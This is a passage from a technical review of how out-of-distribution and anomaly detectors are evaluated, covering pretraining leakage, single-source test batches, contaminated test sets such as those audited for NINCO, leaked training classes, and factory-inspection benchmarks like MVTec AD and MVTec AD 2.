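One image per OOD class, or ten images in total, raised the AUROC from about 0.96 to 0.987, removing about two thirds of the remaining ranking errors. Ten images per class raised it to 0.995. In a separate test on bacterial DNA, pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77, and ten labelled examples per class raised it to 0.86.

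Fort and colleagues suggest two uses for this. A team may collect a few known outliers to make a system safer, or may add each outlier it discovers to the next round of training. Both uses are sensible, but both involve outliers that are already known. The 0.995 measures how well a classifier with 110 classes recognises ten of them. The classifier would still have to assign an object from a 111th class to one of those 110, and the score doesn't show which one it would choose.

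The same caution applies to Fort and colleagues' human baseline. They sorted the images themselves and reached an AUROC of about 0.96, but their task was to pick out pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they knew exactly what counted as OOD. The fine-tuned transformer matched this AUROC without a list of the OOD classes, though its pretraining data probably included them.

Fort and colleagues needed no OOD images when they used CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. They added the names of the CIFAR-10 classes to the list of possible labels and reached an AUROC of 0.948. The names help only because CLIP already connects them with pictures. More recent models show the same dependence. In 2026, eight of them picked out most of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images when given the correct labels.

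Using a pretrained network is normal practice, and most objects that a user's system encounters will have appeared in a web-scale collection. A benchmark of common objects is therefore a fair test if "unseen" means only "not among the classifier's labels". It is a poor test of whether a detector will flag a new kind of skin lesion or a product that didn't exist when the pretraining data were collected. An evaluation report should name the pretraining data and state whether they contain the OOD classes, with or without labels. A class list can't show this for captioned web images, so the tester would have to search the captions or use images of things that first appeared after the data were collected.

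### Test batches from a single source

Information can also leak during the test. Networks usually process inputs in batches, and test code often runs through the whole ID dataset before the OOD dataset, so every batch contains only one kind of input. If a detector uses any average over the batch, each input's score depends on the other inputs in its batch, which are all of the same kind.

Suppose that four ID inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD inputs have scores of 2, 3, 5 and 6. The tester can group them in two ways:

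```
Pure batches:     ID 1, 2, 3, 6               average 3
                  OOD 2, 3, 5, 6              average 4

Mixed batches:    ID 1, 6 and OOD 2, 5        average 3.5
                  ID 2, 3 and OOD 3, 6        average 3.5
```

The table gives the AUROC for three ways of scoring the same eight inputs.

| Anomaly score | Pure batches | Mixed batches |
|---|---|---|
| The input's own score | 0.656 | 0.656 |
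| The average of its batch | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its own score minus the average of its batch | 0.5 | 0.656 |

The batch average separates the pure batches perfectly, although the two groups overlap heavily. In the mixed batches, it carries no information about any single input. The AUROC of 1 is also degenerate, because two pure batches allow only one comparison. If all eight inputs came from the same distribution, one batch would still usually have the higher average, and the AUROC would be 1 about as often as 0.

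The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Batch normalisation, a common type of network layer, subtracts the batch average during training and should switch to stored averages for testing. If the tester forgets to switch it and each batch comes from a single distribution, subtracting the batch average can remove the difference that the detector needs.

Large batches make small differences easy to detect. If ID scores follow N(0, 1) and OOD scores follow N(0.5, 1), the AUROC for the averages of pure batches of n inputs is:

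```
Φ( 0.5 · √(n/2) )
```

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result is 0.638 for single inputs, 0.868 for batches of ten and 0.9998 for batches of 100. This is also why the typicality test did much better on batches of ten house numbers than on batches of two. By contrast, one OOD input among 99 ID inputs would move the batch average by only 0.005, a twentieth of its standard deviation.

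A detector can legitimately use batch information when inputs of one kind arrive together in deployment. A scratched lens, for example, affects every frame from a camera, so a monitor can reasonably judge 100 frames at once. The result is a score for batches, so its precision depends on the number of batches, not the number of frames. A tester should report the size and make-up of the batches and whether the detector used any statistics from them. An easy check is to shuffle the ID and OOD inputs together and run the test again, since a detector that scores each input separately will give the same scores in any order.

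## Audits of how test sets were built

A detector's score can be too high if it has seen examples of the test outliers. Mistakes in building a test set can also make the score too low, by counting correct outputs as errors. Researchers have found ImageNet objects in images labelled OOD, held-out classes that overlap with the remaining ones, and a class that counted as OOD although its training examples were still in the data used to fit the detector.

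### ImageNet objects in images labelled OOD

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) audited the OOD test sets commonly paired with ImageNet-1k. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an ImageNet object, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each set and ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

In-distribution (ID) content entered the test sets in two ways. Categorical contamination comes from the choice of classes. The Places test set, for example, was supposed to contain only scenes absent from ImageNet, but it includes "hayfield" and "lagoon", which overlap with the ImageNet classes "hay" and "seashore". The largest group in Species, a collection of animals, plants and fungi, mostly coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Incidental contamination occurs when a class is suitable but some of its images also show an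 ImageNet object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky.

The "striped" category of Textures often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues reported that detection on this category was close to chance. If their version included the zebras, some of the apparent errors were zebras correctly recognized as in-distribution.

### What a perfect detector would score

Suppose a share c of the images labelled OOD are really ID. A perfect detector gives every genuine OOD image a higher anomaly score than any ID image. If the contaminated images get the same range of scores as other ID images, each outscores a random ID image half the time, which has the same effect on AUROC as a tie. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the contaminated ones:

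```
AUROC = (1 − c) · 1 + c · ½     = 1 − c/2
FPR95 = (1 − c) · 0 + c · 0.95  = 0.95c
```

If half of the images are contaminated, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.75 and an FPR95 of 47.5%. The table shows what the formulas give for the shares of contaminated images that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

| OOD test set | Images with an ImageNet object | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
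|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.703 | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.715 | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 0.733 | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 0.792 | 39.5% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 0.809 | 36.3% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 0.840 | 30.5% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% | 0.866 | 25.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.872 | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.899 | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.976 | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.988 | 2.4% |

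The shares near 50% come from samples of 400 images, so their standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. An earlier team had removed four categories from Textures that overlapped with ImageNet, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20% of the images in that version still showed an ImageNet object.

Real detectors can beat these limits, because contaminated images often don't look like ordinary ID images. The familiar object may be small, partly hidden or next to something unfamiliar. On Species, where the table gives a perfect detector an FPR95 of 54.2%, Rozumnyi and colleagues reached 40.2% with EVA02-L, and 15.1% on the sample without ImageNet objects. If one detector produced both results and 57% of the full set is contaminated, it accepted only about 59% of the contaminated images:

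```
0.57 × 0.59 + 0.43 × 0.151 ≈ 0.40
```

It therefore flagged about 41% of the images that showed a familiar object, and each of these errors counted as a success. A detector can get an FPR95 below 0.95c, the "perfect" score, only by wrongly flagging more than 5% of the contaminated images.

### Which detectors lose the most

Let A be the share of contaminated images that a detector accepts, and G the share of genuine OOD images that it accepts. Removing the contaminated images changes its FPR95 as follows:

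```
before cleaning:   c · A + (1 − c) · G
after cleaning:    G
improvement:       c · (A − G)
```

The more clearly a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar content, the larger A − G is and the more contamination hurts its score. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how much cleaning the test sets improved the scores of two detectors on a vision transformer. On Species, cleaning lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the softmax baseline and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis detector. Dividing by c gives differences between A and G of about 45 and 58 points. On Places, the improvements were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had reduced the Mahalanobis detector's measured advantage on both datasets.

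Contamination can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, half of the images are contaminated:

| | Contaminated images accepted | Genuine OOD images accepted | FPR95 on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Detector 2 | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Detector 2 has the better FPR95, although it misses three times as many genuine OOD images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show real pictures on which this happens, including one of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. The vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough for the softmax baseline to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with too little confidence for the baseline to accept it, which counted as a success.

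Whether the flying fox image counts as OOD depends on the definition. The flying fox is the main subject and belongs to no ImageNet class, so a user who wants the main subject identified might prefer that the detector flag the image. A hayfield labelled OOD is a mistake under either definition. The audit's percentages combine both types of contamination, so they don't show how many of the labels depend on the definition.

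Rankings changed when Bitterwolf and colleagues moved from the older sets to NINCO, their clean test set. On one vision transformer, the best detector changed from ViM to Mahalanobis, and the relative Mahalanobis detector rose from sixth place to second. With the softmax baseline, transformers pretrained with CLIP were the best networks on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO. However, NINCO also contains different kinds of images, which could change the rankings even without cleaning. Comparisons of the older sets before and after cleaning are better evidence of the effect of contamination, because the remaining images are the same.

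### Building NINCO

NINCO stands for "No ImageNet Class Objects" and has 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and others from collections of food, household objects and scenes. Bitterwolf and colleagues researched each class and inspected every image themselves. They removed an image if an ImageNet object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also rejected classes that fitted any of the names of an ImageNet class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one name of ImageNet's orangutan class is just "orangutan", although another is the scientific name of the Bornean species.

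The people checking the images saw a vision transformer's five most likely labels beside each one, to help them remember the thousand classes. The labels probably helped them find many hidden objects, but also made it easier to miss an object that the network had overlooked.

Average results hide wide differences among the 64 classes. The best combination of network and detector, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted on average 27.5% of the images in a class. It accepted none of the sweet peas, but 84% of the doughnuts, which resemble ImageNet's bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with ImageNet's sea lions. A transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, which has a class for fur seals, recognised 92% of the fur seals, so the images contain enough information to identify most of them.

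NINCO is clean, but its images come from outside ImageNet's collection process, so the warning from Rozumnyi and colleagues about covariate shift applies to them too. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a much larger dataset, also calls NINCO relatively small.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k inflates scores on NINCO, as it may on *ImageNet-OOD*. They compared classes that have a counterpart in ImageNet-21k with classes that don't, and found no substantial difference in how much pretrained networks gained. However, most of the 64 classes have a counterpart, so the group without one is small.

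### Unit tests with artificial images

NINCO's photographs don't include the black frames that a failed camera might send, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 unit tests of 400 artificial images each, which Müller and Hein later used. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because accepting every image in one of 64 classes raises the average false positive rate by only 1.6 percentage points.

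The table gives the share of images that three detectors accepted on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

| Network and detector | NINCO photographs | Black | White | Shades of grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, softmax baseline | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
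| Transformer, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, softmax baseline | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

ViM beat the softmax baseline on the photographs with both networks, but it accepted every plain white image. With the transformer, it rejected every plain black image, so passing one simple test is weak evidence that a detector will pass another. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A detector based on the angle between an image's features and each class's average features failed several tests on only seven.

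These failures are easier to interpret than most benchmark scores because a black frame clearly contains no ImageNet object. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a detector works well, since the softmax baseline passed nearly all the tests in the table but accepted about half of the unfamiliar photographs.

### Holding out each class in turn

In tests that split one dataset by class, the classes may overlap in the space where a detector measures distances. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences in *Testing the Test*, using three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. They held out each class in turn, fitted detectors on unlabelled images from the other nine, and tested whether the held-out class looked more unusual than those nine.

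The result can depend on which class the tester holds out, even when the scoring rule is fixed. Suppose three classes form tight clusters at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and the anomaly score is the distance from the average of the two normal classes.

| Held-out class | Average of the normal classes | Score of normal points | Score of held-out points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
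| At 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The class in the middle looks more normal than the normal classes. The detector correctly measures distance from the average, but that distance doesn't match the tester's choice of what counts as an anomaly.

Ascárate and colleagues define neighbourhood leakage to measure how far classes mix. For an image i, it is the share of its k nearest neighbours that belong to another class:

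```
leakage(i) = (neighbours of i with a different label) / k
```

An image's leakage is the share of its nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. If six of a cat picture's ten nearest neighbours aren't cats, its leakage is 0.6. The dataset's leakage is the average over all images. It is 0 if every image has neighbours only from its own class. With ten equally common classes, it would be about 0.9 if an image's position revealed nothing about its class.

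They then count how often the detector's ranking goes each way. Let K be the number of classes, n₊ the number of held-out classes with an AUROC clearly above 0.5, and n₋ the number clearly below it, ignoring values within a small margin such as 0.05:

```
inversion rate        = share of held-out classes with AUROC < 0.5
direction instability = 1 − max(n₊, n₋) / K
```

In the example with three clusters, both values are 1/3. The table gives the results for real data, averaged over three detectors: nearest-neighbour distance, Isolation Forest (which measures how easily random splits isolate a point) and Local Outlier Factor (which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours). The detectors used either raw pixels or short codes from a VAE trained only on the normal images.

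| Dataset | Input to the detector | Leakage | Inversion rate | Share near chance | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE codes | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE codes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
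| Imagenette | VAE codes | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Each row summarises 30 AUROC values, one for each combination of class and detector. In pixel space, one of the 30 was below 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 13 on CIFAR-10. Only four of the CIFAR-10 values were close to chance, so most detectors produced a clear ranking, but its direction depended on the held-out class. On Imagenette, nearly half of the values in pixel space were close to chance. Imagenette's higher direction instability therefore partly reflects uninformative scores, which the formula also counts.

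Leakage separates Fashion-MNIST from the two harder datasets, but three datasets are limited evidence that it predicts instability in general. Leakage also doesn't explain the difference within Fashion-MNIST, where the VAE codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but a much higher inversion rate. In the example with three clusters, leakage is 0 and the ranking still reverses, so low leakage doesn't guarantee a stable direction. Ascárate and colleagues recommend reporting both measures alongside AUROC.

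### Why reversing the score doesn't help

As with RankFeat, reversing the score would correct the ranking for some held-out classes and worsen it for others. A user doesn't know which kind of anomaly will arrive next. Choosing a direction separately for each class would require the correct labels, and it would raise even random scores slightly above chance.

A better detector might rank every held-out class correctly, without any reversal. Ascárate and colleagues reply that a developer could get this result by exploiting quirks of a particular split rather than finding a general sign of unusualness. This is a good reason to distrust a detector tuned on the same ten classes, but a weaker objection to better features, because leakage depends on how a detector represents the images. Pixels and small VAE codes represent the content of photographs poorly, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show that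 a class split is unsuitable for every detector.

### A training class that counted as OOD

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced another below-chance score to a mistake in the fit set. The test ran LayoutLMv3, a transformer that processes the text and layout of a page, on scanned documents from the Tobacco collection. The detector switches off parts of the network in 25 combinations and describes the network's responses with 77 numbers. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and those of the fit set.

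Memos counted as OOD in the test because they resemble some of the other documents. But the network had been trained on memos, and the fit set still included those memos. Given that fit set, the detector correctly treated memos as normal, and its AUROC was 0.326.

Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and the fit set, and retrained the network. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last column is for a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples.

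| Memos | 77-number detector | Mahalanobis on ordinary features | Nearest neighbour | Classifier with OOD labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training data and fit set | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Removed, network retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

In another test, Balachandran kept the original network and fit set but used advertisements, which had never been in the training data, as OOD inputs. The 77-number detector's AUROC was 0.936. This supports the diagnosis, since the detector already worked on a class that was new to the network.

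A leaked class doesn't have to score below chance. If all classes are in the fit set, the AUROC of class a against class b and that of class b against class a add up to 1:

```
AUROC(a against b) + AUROC(b against a) = 1
```

If the tester labels each equally large class OOD in turn, without changing the fit set, the average AUROC must be exactly 0.5. Compact, typical classes score below 0.5 and unusual ones above it. In Balachandran's controlled experiments, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC ranged from 0.251 to 0.756 over 20 deliberately leaked cases and averaged 0.499, very close to this prediction. The AUROC of 0.326 for memos thus reflects both the leak and how typical the memos looked to that detector.

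### A diagnostic for the leak

Balachandran turned the pattern in the memo results into a rule for finding such leaks. It raises an alarm if a test set meets both of these conditions:

```
AUROC of a linear classifier with OOD labels           ≥ 0.95
better AUROC of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour      < 0.65
```

A network learns to separate the classes it trains on, so a classifier given labels should easily recognise a leaked class, and a detector fitted on that class should not flag it as unusual. A new class that is simply hard to detect may also get a low score from the detectors, but it should be harder for the classifier to separate.

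To test the rule, Balachandran fine-tuned four networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The leaked cases used single CIFAR-10 classes or groups of five CIFAR-100 classes. The matched clean cases used the same networks and classes but left those classes out of the fit set.

| Type of test set | Cases | Better detector's AUROC | Alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
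| Class leaked into the fit set | 20 | 0.25 to 0.78 | 18 | 18 |
| Same class removed from the fit set | 20 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0 | 20 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 1 | 11 |

The rule found 18 of the 20 leaks and passed 31 of the 32 clean cases. Both missed leaks involved cats from CIFAR-10, which the detectors scored as unusual even when the fit set included them. The false alarm came from the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard even without a leak.

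The matched cases are strong evidence about the cause, because only the fit set changed. They don't measure how well the detectors would find new classes, since the networks had still trained on the classes in question. Balachandran acknowledges that the 52 cases come from only four networks, so they aren't 52 independent tests.

The classifier condition made no difference in any of these cases, so the detector score alone decided whether the rule raised an alarm. All the leaks met the condition, but so did the only clean case with a low detector score, which caused the false alarm. The condition helped most clearly in a test on newsgroup messages about Mac hardware, a new topic that the detectors hardly distinguished from the familiar ones. The classifier's AUROC there was 0.91, so the rule correctly raised no alarm. One such case is little evidence that the rule can generally distinguish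 a leaked class from a hard one.

The rule also failed to reliably detect the leak that led to it. Applied to the network's ordinary features, as Balachandran recommends, it flagged the leaked memos in only two of five training runs. It flagged them reliably only when applied to the 77 numbers, but there it also raised false alarms for three of five CIFAR-10 classes that Balachandran had removed from the fit set.

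A tester who has the fit set's labels can find this mistake more simply by checking whether the supposed OOD class is among them. The comparison with and without the class also requires the labels, because the tester must know which examples to remove. The rule is more useful when the fit set's labels are missing.

### Twenty-four standard pairings

Balachandran then applied the rule to 24 common pairings of image datasets, using the same four networks. The rule raised one alarm, for the same CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair as before, and none on the 18 far-OOD pairings. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but not much evidence of how often published benchmarks contain leaks, because a fit set taken only from the ID dataset can't include training images from another dataset.

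A test set can pass this rule and still be mostly contaminated, as the pairing of CIFAR-10 with STL-10 shows. Balachandran treats STL-10, another collection of photographs, as near-OOD, but it shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, including dogs, ships and trucks. If the shared classes account for 90% of STL-10's images, a perfect detector of new classes would have an AUROC of only 0.55. The rule did not flag STL-10 for either network. The better detector scored 0.803 with the ResNet and 0.767 with the transformer, presumably because it responded to differences in how the two collections look.

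### Signals that a detector finds only with labels

With the leak removed, Balachandran compared the classifier that had OOD labels with detectors that used only ID data. Across 19 clean settings, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00 and usually higher than any detector's. Balachandran calls the signals in such cases decodable but not detectable. The table gives five examples.

| ID data / OOD data | Best detector without OOD labels | Classifier with OOD labels |
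|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Film reviews / newsgroup messages | 0.927 | 0.994 |
| Tobacco documents / memos | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Tobacco documents / résumés | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| Newsgroup messages / Mac hardware | 0.595 | 0.882 |

"Not detectable" describes the Mac hardware result well but overstates the others, where detectors without labels still put at least 88% of pairs in the right order. The comparison is also uneven because the classifier used the 77 numbers, while two of the detectors used the network's full features. In one test with news articles, Mahalanobis distance on the full features had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.918 for the classifier.

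Some gap is expected, because the classifier learns from the labels which difference to look for, as the oracle of Li and colleagues does from OOD labels. The 77-number detector scored lower than Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary features in 10 of the 12 clean settings where the paper tabulates both.

Balachandran also reported that the gap grows as OOD data become more similar to ID data, with a correlation of −0.79, but retracted this claim in the same paper. The measure of dissimilarity was the Mahalanobis detector's own AUROC, so a low AUROC both made the data look similar and tended to widen the gap. With an independent measure of dissimilarity, the correlation was −0.035.

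### Two diagnostics for different faults

Neighbourhood leakage and Balachandran's rule are both meant to explain scores near or below chance, and neither requires retraining the network. Neighbourhood leakage measures whether classes mix, while Balachandran's rule is used to find a class that is separate from the others but that the detector has learned to treat as normal. For example, leaked memos can form a tight cluster, with mostly other memos as neighbours, and still look normal because that cluster is part of the fit set.

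Balachandran tested a version of Ascárate and colleagues' index on the same 52 cases. For each image labelled OOD, the index calculates the share of ID images among that image's 50 nearest neighbours. The average share was 0.087 in the leaked cases and 0.094 in the clean ones, and the index separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.52. The score behind Balachandran's rule had an AUROC of 0.995.

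The index had almost no chance of doing well in this test because it uses only the test images, and the 20 leaked cases differ from their matched controls only in the fit set. Its value should therefore be the same for both members of each pair, which gives an AUROC of 0.5 on those pairs however well it detects other problems. The result shows that the index can't detect this kind of leak, which it wasn't designed to do. Balachandran also calls the two diagnostics complementary, but didn't run the rule on the class splits that Ascárate and colleagues had found unstable.

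Both papers are preprints from June and July 2026, and Balachandran is an independent researcher working alone. The mechanisms are easy to verify with small examples like those above. It is much less certain how well either diagnostic works on other benchmarks, particularly Balachandran's rule, whose thresholds come from one leak.

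## Factory inspection, text and the monitoring of language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs of animals and everyday objects, with time series as the main exception. Factory inspection, text classification and the monitoring of language models use many of the same anomaly scores, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance. In all three fields, a detector can be almost perfect on one test and do little better than chance on another.

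### Intact and damaged products

In factory inspection, ID images show intact products and OOD images show the same kind of product with a defect. The standard benchmark is MVTec AD, which the machine-vision software company MVTec built from over 5,000 photographs in 15 categories, such as carpet, bottles and screws. Detectors train only on images of intact products and are tested on 467 images of intact products and 1,258 of damaged ones. *MLG-STPM*, which proposes a detector for mislabelled training data, counts over 70 kinds of artificially made defects in the benchmark. *PB-IAD* (2025) uses one category to represent stable production because the images vary little and have uniform lighting.

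A tester can score whole images or the marked regions within them. Image AUROC measures whether damaged products get higher anomaly scores than intact ones. AU-PRO measures how well the detector marks the damaged area. For each share f of defect-free pixels that the detector wrongly flags, PRO(f) is the share of a defect's area that it correctly flags, averaged over all defects. AU-PRO averages this up to a limit L:

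```
AU-PRO = (1/L) · ∫₀ᴸ PRO(f) df
```

A perfect detector has an AU-PRO of 100%. A detector that flags pixels at random has PRO(f) = f at every false-positive rate f, so its AU-PRO is L/2, where L is the upper limit on f. That is 15% at the usual limit of 0.30 and 2.5% at a stricter limit of 0.05.

INP-Former, a detector from 2025, summarises each image's most common patterns in six vectors called prototypes and tries to reconstruct a pretrained network's features from them. A scratch matches none of the common patterns, so the reconstruction is poor there and the anomaly score is high. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained the detector in *Reproducing INP-Former* and obtained an image AUROC of 0.997 on MVTec AD, the same as in the original paper. The retrained detector reached 1.000 in eight of the 15 categories.

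Even so, the detector missed many small defects once a threshold was applied. Liang and Osorio Rivera pooled the categories and set the threshold two standard deviations above the average score of intact products. Only 63.6% of the 250 images with the smallest defects scored above it. The AUROC of 0.997 is an average of separate results for each category, so unlike a shared threshold, it doesn't require scores for bottles and screws to be comparable.

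The near-perfect score also depends on having intact examples of the same products. A version trained on a different collection of industrial products had an AUROC of only 0.692 on MVTec AD and 0.515 on VisA, another inspection benchmark. Liang and Osorio Rivera raised its AUROC on MVTec AD to 0.982 by training about 5% of its parameters on intact products from that benchmark.

### A harder set of products

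*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading detectors on MVTec AD and VisA often differed by less than one percentage point in AU-PRO. Because training is partly random, such small differences are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

MVTec's replacement dataset has over 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Vials and fruit jelly are transparent, while rice, walnuts and wall plugs lie in overlapping heaps. Intact products vary more than in the older set, and some defects are extremely small. One test split uses regular lighting, and another has the same scenes under varied lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers for both on its server, so developers can't tune their detectors on them directly. A third split has public answers.

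In 2025, every detector that Heckler-Kram and colleagues tested had an average AU-PRO below 60%. Liang and Osorio Rivera compare the two datasets more directly, because they trained several versions of INP-Former on each. The table uses the public split of MVTec AD 2 and an AU-PRO limit of 0.30. The default version adds two training losses to the basic one, and the version without prototypes gives the reconstruction step the full set of image features.

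| Version of INP-Former | Whole images, AUROC, MVTec AD | Whole images, AUROC, MVTec AD 2 | Pixel regions, AU-PRO, MVTec AD | Pixel regions, AU-PRO, MVTec AD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prototypes, basic | 0.982 | 0.599 | 91.6% | 48.2% |
| Six prototypes, basic | 0.996 | 0.648 | 95.1% | 56.5% |
| Six prototypes, default | 0.997 | 0.634 | 94.9% | 54.9% |
| One prototype, otherwise default | 0.984 | 0.658 | 92.2% | 57.4% |

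The default detector's image AUROC dropped from nearly 1 to 0.634. Its pixel AUROC fell much less, from 0.985 to 0.880. Pixel AUROC weights each defect in proportion to its area, so tiny defects hardly affect it.

The version with one prototype did clearly worse than the version with six on the old dataset but better on the new one. It also had the higher AU-PRO on both hidden splits. Each version was trained only once, so the lead could be due to chance in training. But the old benchmark's results evidently did not indicate that six prototypes might do worse on other products.

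The default version's image AUROC was 0.461 for wall plugs and 0.525 for cans. There are 15 damaged and 12 intact can images for each lighting condition. For a detector with no skill, the standard error of AUROC with m damaged and n intact images is:

```
√( (m + n + 1) / (12 · m · n) ) = √( 28 / 2,160 ) ≈ 0.11
```

No other category has more images per condition than cans do, and photographing the same scenes under several lights adds less information than photographing new scenes. The score of 0.461 could therefore result from guessing and doesn't establish that the detector ranks wall plugs in reverse. The same detector had an AU-PRO of 1.2% on cans at the stricter limit, which is less than the 2.5% expected from flagging pixels at random.

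### Lighting and image size

The two hidden splits show the same scenes, so the difference between them isolates the effect of lighting better than most comparisons between datasets do. The table gives AU-PRO, which measures pixel regions, at a limit of 0.05. PatchCore compares each small part of an image with stored parts of intact products, and EfficientAD is a detector designed for speed. Liang and Osorio Rivera took the scores for both methods from Heckler-Kram and colleagues.

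| Detector | Image width in pixels | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 256 | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| PatchCore | 256 | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| EfficientAD | 512 | 40.0% | 25.3% |
| PatchCore | 512 | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| INP-Former, one prototype | 392 | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| INP-Former, six prototypes | 392 | 34.5% | 28.5% |

At a width of 256 pixels, EfficientAD scored higher than PatchCore under regular lighting but nearly seven points lower under varied lighting. A factory with stable lamps could reasonably choose a different detector from one where daylight through large windows changes the lighting.

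Image size mattered at least as much. Doubling the width raised PatchCore's score by 13 points under regular lighting and EfficientAD's by 9. A tiny scratch can disappear when a high-resolution photograph is shrunk, so some of the low scores on MVTec AD 2 reflect lost detail rather than an inability to recognise defects. INP-Former was run at an intermediate image size, which makes it hard to rank against PatchCore and EfficientAD.

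Lighting explains only part of INP-Former's low score. On the public split, the default version had an image AUROC of 0.634 overall and 0.682 when Liang and Osorio Rivera compared only products under regular lighting, which is still far below 0.997. In each of the four lighting conditions that cover all eight products, it scored between 0.642 and 0.693. The overall score is lower than any of these, probably because an intact product under one light can get a higher anomaly score than a damaged one under another.

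### Better results on hidden images

The leading detectors improved considerably after the dataset's release. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector entered in a challenge that required the same design and settings for every product. The detector stores features that DINOv3, a pretrained network, extracts from images of intact products. It divides each new image into overlapping squares 640 pixels wide, which preserves more detail than shrinking the whole image to that size, and measures the distance from the image's features to the nearest stored ones. To prepare for changes in lighting, the method randomly brightens or darkens the training images by up to 20%.

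The challenge scored entries by pixel-level F1, counting correctly flagged defect pixels as true positives. The product columns below show results under regular lighting, and the last two columns average all eight products. ISVL, the best 2025 entry in the comparison, was largely based on INP-Former.

| Detector | Fabric | Rice | Wall plugs | Cans | Average, regular lighting | Average, varied lighting |
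|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.115 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| EfficientAD | 0.076 | 0.150 | 0.044 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.080 |
| ISVL | 0.850 | 0.663 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| SuperADD | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.264 | 0.116 | 0.574 | 0.544 |

SuperADD's average combines scores that range from 0.116 on cans to 0.885 on fabric. Varied lighting lowered its score on cans to 0.004. On the public split, it scored exactly 0 on cans, where many defects are barely visible to people.

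PatchCore can have an F1 of 0.037 despite an AU-PRO of 28.8% or more because the two metrics treat false alarms very differently. Suppose a defect covers 0.1% of an image, and a detector marks all of it but also flags 1% of the defect-free pixels. AU-PRO at a limit of 0.05 is then at least 80%, but F1 is only 0.17 because just one in 11 flagged pixels belongs to the defect. F1 also requires a threshold, and a badly chosen one can give a low score even if the anomaly map is good.

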